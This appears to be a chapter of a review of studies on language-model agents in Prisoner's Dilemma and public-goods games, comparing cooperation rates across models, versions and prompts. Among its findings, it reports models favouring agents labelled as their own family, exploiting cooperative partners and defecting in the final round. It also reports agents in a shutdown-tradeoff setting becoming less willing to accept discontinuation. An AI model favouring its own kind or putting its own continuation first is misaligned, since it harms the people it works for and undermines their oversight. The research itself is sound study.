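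The same group describes the method more fully in *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which adds a harsher and a milder set of penalties. Both papers chart results for agents who knew each other's personality and agents who did not. Judging by these charts, knowing mostly made the results more uniform. Buscemi and colleagues report that when two selfish agents played in English and knew each other's personality, the scores varied very little for any of the four models, though they varied more in French. Mistral Large's results also varied less when the agents had this information, but neither paper gives a number for the effect.

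It is doubtful whether this comparison took place. Both groups of researchers write in their methods that agents did not know the opponent's personality, and the prompt that Proverbio and colleagues print doesn't include it. Buscemi and colleagues count 18 versions of the game per model. Three pairings, three sets of penalties and a known or unknown number of rounds already make 18, without varying whether the personality is known, and their total of 72,000 decisions matches that count. The charts may be mislabeled and actually compare known and unknown numbers of rounds. Either way, we can't tell from these studies whether knowing an opponent's personality protects a model.

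The differences between pairings don't depend on that label. Selfish agents exploited cooperative ones in mixed pairs, and two selfish agents usually ended up with high penalties. But the personality words did not have the same effect in every model. Two selfish Mistral agents had lower penalties than two cooperative ones, while for Llama it was nearly the reverse. Two cooperative Claude agents did best of all in English and worst of all in the other four languages.

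Other experiments suggest that a model in a kind role may keep cooperating even when told it is facing a hostile player. Qiu's feeling types were told the opponent's type and still kept cooperating with the thinking types that exploited them. In a game Buscemi and colleagues ran between Adolf Hitler and Mahatma Gandhi, the Hitler character consistently betrayed the Gandhi character, which consistently cooperated. Their standard prompt names the opponent, so the model playing Gandhi was presumably told who it was facing. Neither experiment had a version in which the kind player lacked this information, so it may have helped a little, but it didn't stop the exploitation.

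### How alike the two players are

The argument for defecting in a single round assumes that one player's choice carries no information about the other's, which is questionable when both players are the same program.

Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt and reliably give the same answer will either both cooperate or both defect, and they are better off if both cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, each copy should cooperate, because its own choice is evidence of what the other will do. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns one more point than cooperating whatever the other copy does. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly with imaginary cases, but the situation is fairly realistic for language models.

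In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to a similarity score. The models played one round with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The prompt told them to maximise their points and added that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", with X between 0 and 100. Each model answered ten times at each score.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected practically every time. With a score in the prompt, the models fell into several groups:

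- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven answers out of ten, and dropped back to none at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation.

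The place where the six models switch makes some sense. Let *b* be the chance that the other player makes the same switch as you. If both would otherwise defect, switching to cooperation earns 2 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise, compared with 1 for staying put. If both would otherwise cooperate, switching to defection earns 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, compared with 2. So cooperation is better when

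2*b* > 1 and 2 > *b* + 3(1 − *b*),

and both conditions give *b* > 0.5. Kundu and colleagues build a general theory on this idea. At *b* = 0 it gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 two exact copies choose whatever shared strategy is best for both. With the more usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first condition requires only *b* > 1/3, but the second still requires at least 0.5.

A few models assumed instead that a player who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. Cooperating then earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 3 − 2*b*, so the threshold is 75%. Most of the switches that Kundu and colleagues observed lie between these two thresholds.

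The theory also predicts the effect of changing the payoffs. When the researchers made a cooperative move worth more to the other player, without making the cooperator give up more points, the threshold fell to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10–30%. Their written reasoning was mostly about maximizing their own points and hardly ever about the common good. The score seems to have changed these models' estimates of their own payoffs rather than the weight they gave to the other player's.

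### Where a similarity score comes from

Kundu and colleagues then replaced the made-up similarity scores in the prompt with real ones, calculated for five models using 150 questions from each of four tests. One method counts how often two models give the same answer. In the other, a model reads a second model's answers and explanations and rates how similar they are, without seeing its own answers. The models then played each other with these scores in their prompts. The table shows the average points per player, which is 1 if everybody defected and 2 if everybody cooperated.

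| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Puzzles about decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The exam shows the problem with self-rating. The models' answers differed so much that the models nearly always defected when given the matching score. When they rated each other, they found plenty of similarity in the same material and mostly cooperated.

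High averages can also hide exploitation. The best result in the experiment, 1.80, came from ratings based only on the models' explanations of their answers to the personality questions. This is exactly the average that four models would produce with GPT-5.4 mini if the four always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini always defected, as it had done before at every similarity score. GPT-5.4 mini would then earn 3 points in each match against another model, while the others would average 1.5. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores among the most effective ways they know to get models to cooperate, but a model that trusts such a score is at serious risk from a partner that ignores it.

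The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. In one version, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the score as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed it as unavailable. People can also be influenced by irrelevant similarities. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who seemed to share their birthday.

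The wording also affected some models. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%. Both wordings gave the same information, so a model that changed its move between them wasn't just calculating expected points.

The argument for cooperating is defensible for true copies, but much weaker for two agents that merely run on the same model. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would also need the same surrounding software and instructions. Pal and colleagues found that one added sentence can reverse how Claude plays, so two Claude agents working for different users may behave in opposite ways. A score of 95% on a personality test would not reveal this. An opponent could also invent the score, and Kundu and colleagues advise against using signals that nobody can verify.

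The name of the other model can have a similar effect, even without a score. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo studied how models treat each other in workplace tasks, not Prisoner's Dilemmas, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured their own families. In one task, Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to another Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5.

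### Reputation, behaviour and facial expressions

Repeated games give a model a chance to find out whether what it has heard is true. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds against scripted opponents, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. The moves were two projects, Green and Blue. The researchers varied three things:

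- **Reputation.** Before the game, the model learned that a questionnaire had found the opponent to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it.
- **Strategy.** The opponent was either generous or extortionate. The generous one always returned cooperation and often overlooked defection. The extortionate one cooperated just enough to make cooperation worthwhile, while making sure that it never came out behind.
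- **Emotion.** After each round, the model saw a picture of the opponent's face. A friendly opponent looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. A hostile one looked happy after exploiting it and regretful after mutual cooperation.

The researchers varied the opponent's reputation and its strategy independently, so the reputation was false in a third of the games. In those games, an opponent described as cooperative played an extortionate strategy, or one described as competitive played a generous one.

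The first tests used Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answer without working through a problem at length. Later tests used three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The table shows cooperation rates, but the averages for the older models appear to include human players from an earlier study with the same design.

| | Older models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Good reputation | 58.5% | 61.9% |
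| Bad reputation | 33.4% | 41.5% |
| Generous opponent | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Extortionate opponent | about 20–26% | 17.7% |
| Friendly expressions | 54.6% | no significant overall effect |
| Hostile expressions | 43.6% | no significant overall effect |

The range in the table is an estimate because the figure that De Melo and colleagues report for the older models against extortionate opponents, 33.4%, is the same as their figure for bad reputations and doesn't fit the other averages.

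In a long game against an extortionate opponent, a player earns the most by cooperating, even though the opponent earns more still. A model that rarely cooperates avoids being exploited but ends up with fewer points than it would have earned by cooperating.

The next table compares how much each cue affected each model, measured by partial eta squared. This measure of effect size runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the cue accounts for all the variation not explained by the other cues).

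| | Strategy | Reputation | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |

GPT-4o was the easiest model to mislead, because the opponent's reputation affected its play almost as much as the opponent's moves over 20 rounds. GPT-5.2 relied on reputation much less. In Claude and Gemini, however, reputation had a larger effect on the newer version than on the older one, so reasoning models have not generally stopped using it. All the cues look weak for people because individuals differ so much.

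Emotion is the cue that lost its overall effect, and among the reasoning models only Gemini 3 still responded to it measurably. The change is smaller than this suggests, because Claude's effect size was tiny in both versions (0.012 and 0.009), and the researchers ran 702 games with each older model but only 180 with each newer one, which made small effects harder to detect. Gemini and GPT do seem to have become less responsive. De Melo and colleagues also found that expressions still influenced the reasoning models when the other cues conflicted, for instance when an opponent with a bad reputation played generously. Using more evidence in such cases is sensible, but it means a fake smile could still mislead these models.

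The models' explanations suggest how they handled a false reputation. In one game, an opponent with a good reputation defected in the first round and then looked regretful. All three reasoning models defected in response and said they would cooperate again if the opponent cooperated. In another, a supposedly competitive opponent cooperated in the first round. Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 defected in that round because they expected the opponent to defect, and both switched to cooperation in the second. These are single examples, and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its move.

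A player who adjusts this quickly can lose far more points when an opponent's bad reputation is false than when a good one is. With these payoffs, opening with cooperation against ALLD loses 1 point. Opening with defection against GRIM loses 36, because the player gets 7 points in the first round and 3 in each of the next 19, for a total of 64 instead of 100. The generous opponents in this experiment did not retaliate after a first-round defection, so the models never took that loss.

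Older models also relied on reputation where it was irrelevant. In a second game, the harmony game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. The older models still cooperated only about 60% of the time, and GPT-4o once justified a defection by pointing to the opponent's competitive reputation. The reasoning models always cooperated in this game, so they were evidently better at working out when a fact about the opponent matters.

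In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation should make no difference. GPT-5.2 always defected against generous opponents, and Claude 4.6 always cooperated with them. Gemini 3 always cooperated with opponents who had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more with a friendly face than with a hostile one. An opponent who knows it is playing Claude can therefore safely defect in the last round, and one playing Gemini could do the same by inventing a good reputation. De Melo and colleagues make a similar point about opponents who know which model they face and time their defection accordingly.

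### A new partner every round

Researchers might also tell a model only that it will face a new opponent each round. This should matter a great deal, because each round is effectively a separate game if the new opponents aren't told how the model played before.

Gao and Raffo tested five small open models over 100 rounds, once with the same partner and once after telling the models in the prompt that their partners would change.

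| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, like Phi, cooperated more when partners changed. People cut their cooperation by about half, and none of the models cut theirs by nearly as much.

Cooperating did not hurt the models in this experiment. Qwen scored 300 points in the changing-partners condition, compared with a human average of 157. That score is possible only if Qwen and its partner both cooperated in every round. But the partner was a single agent without memory, not a changing group that might include defectors. If Qwen had cooperated in every round with a constant defector, the defector would have scored 400 points and Qwen zero.

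Several features of the design may have raised the models' cooperation. With changing partners, the models received no record of what particular opponents had done, so they had little chance to learn that strangers often defect. The people in the original experiment could learn this from their own results. The prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to calculate the best strategy. The cooperative move, Blue, came first in the prompt, so a model that simply prefers the first option would appear to cooperate every time. Gao and Raffo don't report a version with the colours reversed, which would have been an easy way to check whether order explains Qwen's 100% cooperation.

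Most of the larger models in the single-round tests by Pal and colleagues and by Kundu and colleagues defected when the prompt gave only the rules. Larger models therefore seem better at taking into account that they won't play the same partner again.

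## How cooperation changes from one model version to the next

When a company replaces a model with its successor, the new model may treat its partners quite differently. Sakai and colleagues compared three OpenAI models, but the widest comparison is by Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven companies. The models played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. The games included social dilemmas, auctions, bargaining games and coordination games, in which players gain by making matching choices.

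The models behaved similarly in many of these games. Their success rates in coordination games, for example, ranged only from 62% to 85%. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% to 71.5%.

### Cooperation rates by company

Each prompt gave the rules, the full record of past rounds and the total number of rounds, usually ten. It labelled the moves with random letters and contained no persona.

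The headline cooperation rates pool ten games, although Affonso's overview figure labels them as rates for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Four of the games are Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games, in which players pay into a common pot. The other three are about overusing a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill and going to a crowded bar. In the harshest Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, so a lower cooperation rate isn't always worse for the pair.

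| Company | Mostly smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |
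| Others | Qwen 3.5 Flash 49.4%, Ministral 14B 37.5%, DeepSeek R1 36.6%, DeepSeek V3 31.0%, Llama 3.3 19.9% | – |

The table leaves out separate "thinking" versions of Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Affonso highlights that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models, rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's, and stayed at 69–72% in Anthropic's larger models. GPT-5 Mini defects in about 94% of its moves and GPT-4o Mini in about 50%, so the newer model defects a little less than twice as often. Affonso mistakenly warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, a number that comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's.

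He also calls the company the dominant predictor of cooperation, but his published rates only weakly support this. The company accounts for about 40% of the variation between the 25 models. Which of the two columns a model belongs to accounts for about 36%, even though there are seven companies and only two columns. The nine larger models cooperate 55% of the time on average, and the other sixteen 30%.

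### Four ways of responding to the other player

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after the other player cooperated and right after the other player defected, because a cooperation rate doesn't show whom a model cooperates with. He describes four types of response.

| Type | Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
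| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Unconditional defector | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The supplement adds two categories, moderate and weak reciprocators, for models in between. GPT-4o Mini is a moderate reciprocator (67.2% and 18.3%), and GPT-5.3 is a weak one (34.0% and 1.8%).

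The line between the first two types is doubtful. Affonso likens strict reciprocators to TFT and grudge-holders to GRIM, and counts a model as a grudge-holder if it cooperates less than 3% of the time after a defection. (By this rule GPT-4.1, at 1.5%, should be a grudge-holder, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.) However, TFT and GRIM both always defect right after a defection, and differ in what they do once the other player has gone back to cooperating. The published rates don't separate those rounds from rounds of unbroken cooperation. Gemini's lower rate after cooperation may also simply reflect defection in the last round. A player that returns every cooperative move except in the last of ten rounds has a rate of about 89%, because it defects after one of nine such moves.

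Llama 3.3 is the strangest case. When Pal and colleagues asked the same model what it would do after a round of mutual cooperation, it always chose to cooperate again. The conflict may be due to a randomisation described in Affonso's supplement, in which the letter for cooperation could change between rounds of the same game. If the letter did change, the record of past rounds would have been hard to follow, and weaker models would probably have had the most difficulty. Affonso reports no test of whether the models understood the rules.

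Confusion is a poor explanation for GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, though. A model choosing at random would cooperate about half the time, but GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. The text it wrote alongside its moves also used "optimal" and "equilibrium" about ten times as often as "fairness" or "trust", which suggests that it worked out the best move for a single round without considering later rounds.

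### Smaller and larger models met different opponents

The sixteen models in the first column played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five games planned for each pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once per game. Some of the gap between tiers (the size classes within a generation) may therefore come from the difference in opponents, since three of the sixteen models almost always defected.

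Suppose a TFT player meets ALLC, ALLD, GRIM and another TFT player for ten rounds each. It cooperates in every round with three of them and in only the first round with ALLD, which makes 31 cooperative moves out of 40, or 78%. If it instead meets one TFT player and three ALLD players, it makes 13 cooperative moves out of 40, or 33%. The same strategy produces cooperation rates 45 points apart, which is more than the 32-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

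Affonso's response rates allow a rough correction. If the other players cooperate in a share *c* of rounds, a model's cooperation rate from the second round on is

*c* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *c*) × (rate after defection).

Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds that came before one of its moves, and Haiku 4.5's opponents did so in 50%. The table shows these two values swapped.

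| | With Opus 4.6's opponents | With Haiku 4.5's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 37% |

The actual cooperation rates are 68% and 37%, a gap of 31 points. If the other players had made the same mix of moves in both cases, the gap would be between 12 and 17 points. The same calculation reduces the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini from about 15 points to 5.

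This probably overcorrects, because opponents such as TFT respond to how they are treated, so Haiku must have provoked some of the defections it met. The response rates could also change against other opponents. Still, it's hard to conclude from these data that Anthropic's larger models are 30 points more cooperative than its small one, or that cooperation generally increases with model size. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, cooperated as much as Gemini 3 Pro despite facing tougher opponents.

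The opponent makes little difference to how often OpenAI's newest small models cooperate. GPT-5 Mini cooperated after only about one in ten of its opponents' cooperative moves, so it could not have cooperated much more than 10% of the time with any opponent.

### Which changes between generations hold up

OpenAI's fall from 50.3% to 1.5% is between a Mini model and a Nano model, but cooperation also fell within each tier. It went from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% across the Mini models, and from 15.1% to 1.5% across the Nano models. These models had similar opponents.

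The steady decline in cooperation doesn't extend to the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0%, and GPT-5.4 48.4%, so cooperation dropped and then recovered. With so few games per model, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 (45–62%) and GPT-5.4 (40–57%) overlap a good deal. The study included none of the three models that Sakai and colleagues compared (GPT-3.5-turbo, the full GPT-4o and the full GPT-5).

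Cooperation rose steadily across Google's Flash models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Harsher opponents can't fully explain this drop, because Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in the opening round, before it had seen any of its opponent's moves, in only 63% of games, compared with 87% for Gemini 3 Pro.

In Anthropic's larger models, cooperation changed by only about 2 points for Sonnet and 1 for Opus between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but two consecutive versions are weak evidence of lasting stability.

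*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, which covers older models, reports that OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and did disastrously among hostile players, while Google's Gemini models were ruthless. This is nearly the opposite of how GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash played, but it agrees with the results for the earliest versions Affonso tested, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A description of how one company's models play can evidently go out of date within a generation or two.

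### The last round

The models knew when the game would end, so the last round shows whether they stop cooperating once nobody can punish them. The table gives cooperation rates in three rounds for the nine models with published figures.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
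| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus treats cooperation as a goal in itself, while the Gemini 3 models build trust and then exploit it. He concedes that the Claude models may simply tend not to reason about the end of the game.

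Opus 4.6 seems to have played the last round like any other, even though it cooperated only 57% of the time. That figure averages over all its opponents, including those it was already punishing. Opus 4.6 usually cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and under 5% after an opponent defected. If its opponents cooperated in about 59% of ninth rounds, those rates would produce about 57% cooperation in the tenth.

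GPT-4.1 cooperated in only one of 68 last rounds, which shows that last-round defection also occurs in older models and in models not trained to reason at length. The sharpest change between neighbouring versions is in Claude Sonnet, whose last-round cooperation rose from 32% in version 4.5 to 59% in version 4.6, although its overall rate hardly changed. A change that matters a great deal to a partner in a game with a known end can therefore barely affect the overall rate.

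### Older and newer models against the same opponents

The study by de Melo and colleagues avoids two of these problems. It compares an older and a newer model of a similar tier from each of three companies, and both played 20 rounds against the same generous and extortionate opponents. The last-round figures below cover only games with generous opponents and are totals over the nine combinations of reputation and facial expression.

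| | Cooperation over all rounds | Last round, generous opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | between 43% and 57% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.3% | 61% |
| People | – | 52% |

OpenAI's newer model cooperated more than the older one, although it defected in all 90 of these last rounds. Claude's cooperation didn't change. The three newer models' overall cooperation rates were between 52% and 57%, closer together than those of the older models. De Melo and colleagues also found that the simple strategy that best fitted each newer model was mostly TFT against extortionate opponents and ALLC against generous ones, unless the opponent had a bad reputation. TFT or GRIM would look the same as ALLC against generous opponents, so the ALLC label means little. Affonso,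 by contrast, found that models were becoming less alike.

The results conflict most for Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 8% of moves in Affonso's games and in at least 43% in de Melo and colleagues' games. Affonso's opponents can't be the reason, because the model cooperated on the first move in only 13% of his games. The difference could instead come from the prompt or the games. De Melo and colleagues presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as an investment game with a participant from an online pool. They added 2 points to each of the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which keeps the standard incentives, but only one of the ten games behind Affonso's rate has those incentives. Google's rise between these two generations is 48 points under Affonso's conditions but at most about 9 under de Melo and colleagues', where there may have been no rise.

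The two studies' findings also differ on the last round. Affonso counts Gemini 3 Flash among the models that cooperate until the last round and then defect. In the longer game, it cooperated with generous opponents in 55 of 90 last rounds, including 26 of 30 when the opponent had a good reputation. The model had information in that game that Affonso's prompts lacked, and it evidently used it. It is therefore fair to say that GPT-5.2 defects in the last round, but this is not true of Gemini 3 Flash in general.

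This comparison shows that GPT-5.2 behaved differently from GPT-4o, but not which change between the models was responsible. The researchers asked the newer models to explain every move, but didn't ask the older models to do so in their main runs, because explaining can change behaviour. The newer models also ran at high reasoning settings, and de Melo and colleagues point out that training data, scale and safety training changed along with the ability to reason.

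### Is GPT-5 cooperative?

Pal and colleagues found that GPT-5 cooperated with other models until the last of ten rounds, and Sakai and colleagues found that it limited its cooperation with ALLD and RANDOM. A single strategy can produce both results. For example, a player who follows GRIM for nine rounds and defects in the tenth cooperates 90% of the time with partners who never defect first. With the five fixed strategies, the same player cooperates 90% of the time with ALLC, TFT and GRIM, about 20% with RANDOM and 10% with ALLD, for an average of 60%. GPT-5 may not have played exactly this way.

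GPT-5 Nano is a different matter, since it almost never opens with cooperation. Different opponents can't account for that.

GPT-5 Nano's tier is the most likely explanation for its low cooperation. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time under the same kind of prompt, and GPT-5 Mini was nearly as uncooperative as Nano. In Kundu and colleagues' single-round games, GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told the other player was 100% similar to it. But GPT-5.4 is also a later version than Nano, and none of these studies compares the full GPT-5 with GPT-5 Nano under the same conditions.

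The effect of the reasoning setting is harder to judge. Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal effort, while Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and Nano as non-thinking models and doesn't give their effort setting. If he left it at the default, they probably reasoned more than the full GPT-5 did in the other study, which could also have lowered their cooperation. Last-round defection doesn't need much reasoning, since GPT-5 often did it at minimal effort. GPT-5.2 always did it at the "extra high" setting.

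### What the prompt can do

The wording of a prompt can affect cooperation as much as any change of model version. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds with the usual payoffs, 30 times per condition. They gave both players a strategic persona and changed only whether the prompt presented it as plain text, a fuller description or a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the plain text and 23.0% with the fuller description.

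That drop of 75 points is larger than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Changing the format of the persona shifted cooperation by up to 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Ye and colleagues meant the persona formats to be equivalent, but a fuller description can easily hint at which move to choose. Other changes mattered less. Presenting the game in terms of morality or risk shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points, and changing the layout of the game's history shifted it by up to 6.

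The effect of the prompt also depended on the opponent. The change from plain text to description shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played its own copy, but by an average of 27 points when it played TFT, RANDOM, ALLC and ALLD. This makes sense because two copies with the same prompt both become more inclined to defect and then respond to each other's defections, while a fixed strategy isn't affected by the prompt. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the change when playing themselves, while DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive.

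Affonso planned to vary the story, the stated goal and the personality in his prompts, but didn't do so on a large scale. His ranking of models therefore holds for one style of prompt. Comparing versions requires giving each one the same prompt, but a single prompt isn't enough, because a wording that makes one version hostile may not affect the next.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

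A fair test of model generations would compare successive models of the same tier, such as Mini with Mini. Every model would play the same opponents equally often, with the same payoffs and the same information about the last round. The results would include a separate cooperation rate for each opponent. They would also report opening moves separately, because no opponent has influenced them yet.

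Reasoning effort is hard to match between versions because an older model may have no such setting. Running the newer model at both its lowest and its default effort would show whether the difference between versions depends on reasoning effort. To check whether the difference depends on wording, both versions could be given several prompts that have the same content but are worded differently.

Small differences between models are also hard to detect without many games. In Affonso's data, a typical larger model's cooperation rate had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points across games. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between two such models, researchers would need nearly 200 games from each, or fewer if they compared the models opponent by opponent. The larger models each played between 56 and 90 games, which is enough to distinguish GPT-5.3 from GPT-5.4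 but not to rank the four larger Claude models.

The comparison by de Melo and colleagues comes closest to this standard for OpenAI's larger models, and Affonso's comparisons of the Mini and Flash series come closest for smaller models. The newer versions of OpenAI's larger models cooperated more than the older ones, but the newer versions of its small models cooperated far less, so cooperation may not change in a consistent direction even within one company.

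### The newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from the repeated two-player Prisoner's Dilemma for models released in the second half of the year. Two studies from October tested recent models in other games.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B in a game for six players, who start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends up below the target of 120 units, there is a known probability that everyone loses their remaining units. Players who share the contributions equally must each put in 20 units to reach the target, which is worthwhile for the group only if the probability of loss is at least one half.

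When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. The basic prompt encouraged this by stating that the group "must" reach the target and hinting at an equal split. When a new prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners whose choices made any contribution a waste, and no model consistently stopped contributing. The study tested only one version from each company, so it can't show whether cooperation changed between versions. But it does show that copies of a model can cooperate at a high rate while hardly responding to incentives.

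*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a setting where two agents earn credits and one may agree to be discontinued to raise the total. In the basic version, GPT-5.6 Sol chose who should continue as if to maximise the two agents' combined credits. In a version with repeated evaluation, it became much less willing to give anything up, even though being able to predict a copy's behaviour should have made cooperation more useful. Repetition usually increases cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so these results are a poor guide to how the newest models would play it.

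## Whether more reasoning and longer memory make models less cooperative

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. This could explain why some of them defect more than their predecessors, because the argument for defecting in a single round takes only a few steps and a model that reasons is more likely to reach it. If this is right, switching reasoning on should make a model cooperate less, and a recent model with reasoning switched off should cooperate about as much as an older one.

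Two earlier results count against the simple claim that more reasoning makes models less cooperative. GPT-5 often defected in the last round even at its minimal reasoning setting, and the reasoning models in the study by de Melo and colleagues cooperated more with generous opponents than the older models did.

Defecting is the better choice in a single-round game but often a poor one in a repeated game, so a drop in cooperation in single-round games can't show that reasoning makes a model play worse in repeated ones.

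### Single-round games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested five pairs of models with and without built-in reasoning. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. If both players give, each ends up with 200 points. If both keep, each ends up with 100. If only one gives, that player ends up with nothing and the other with 300.

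They also used a public goods game for four players. Each player keeps 100 points or puts them in a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. For each 100 points contributed, the contributor gets back only 50, but the group gains 100.

The table shows how many of 100 answers were cooperative, first without reasoning and then with it.

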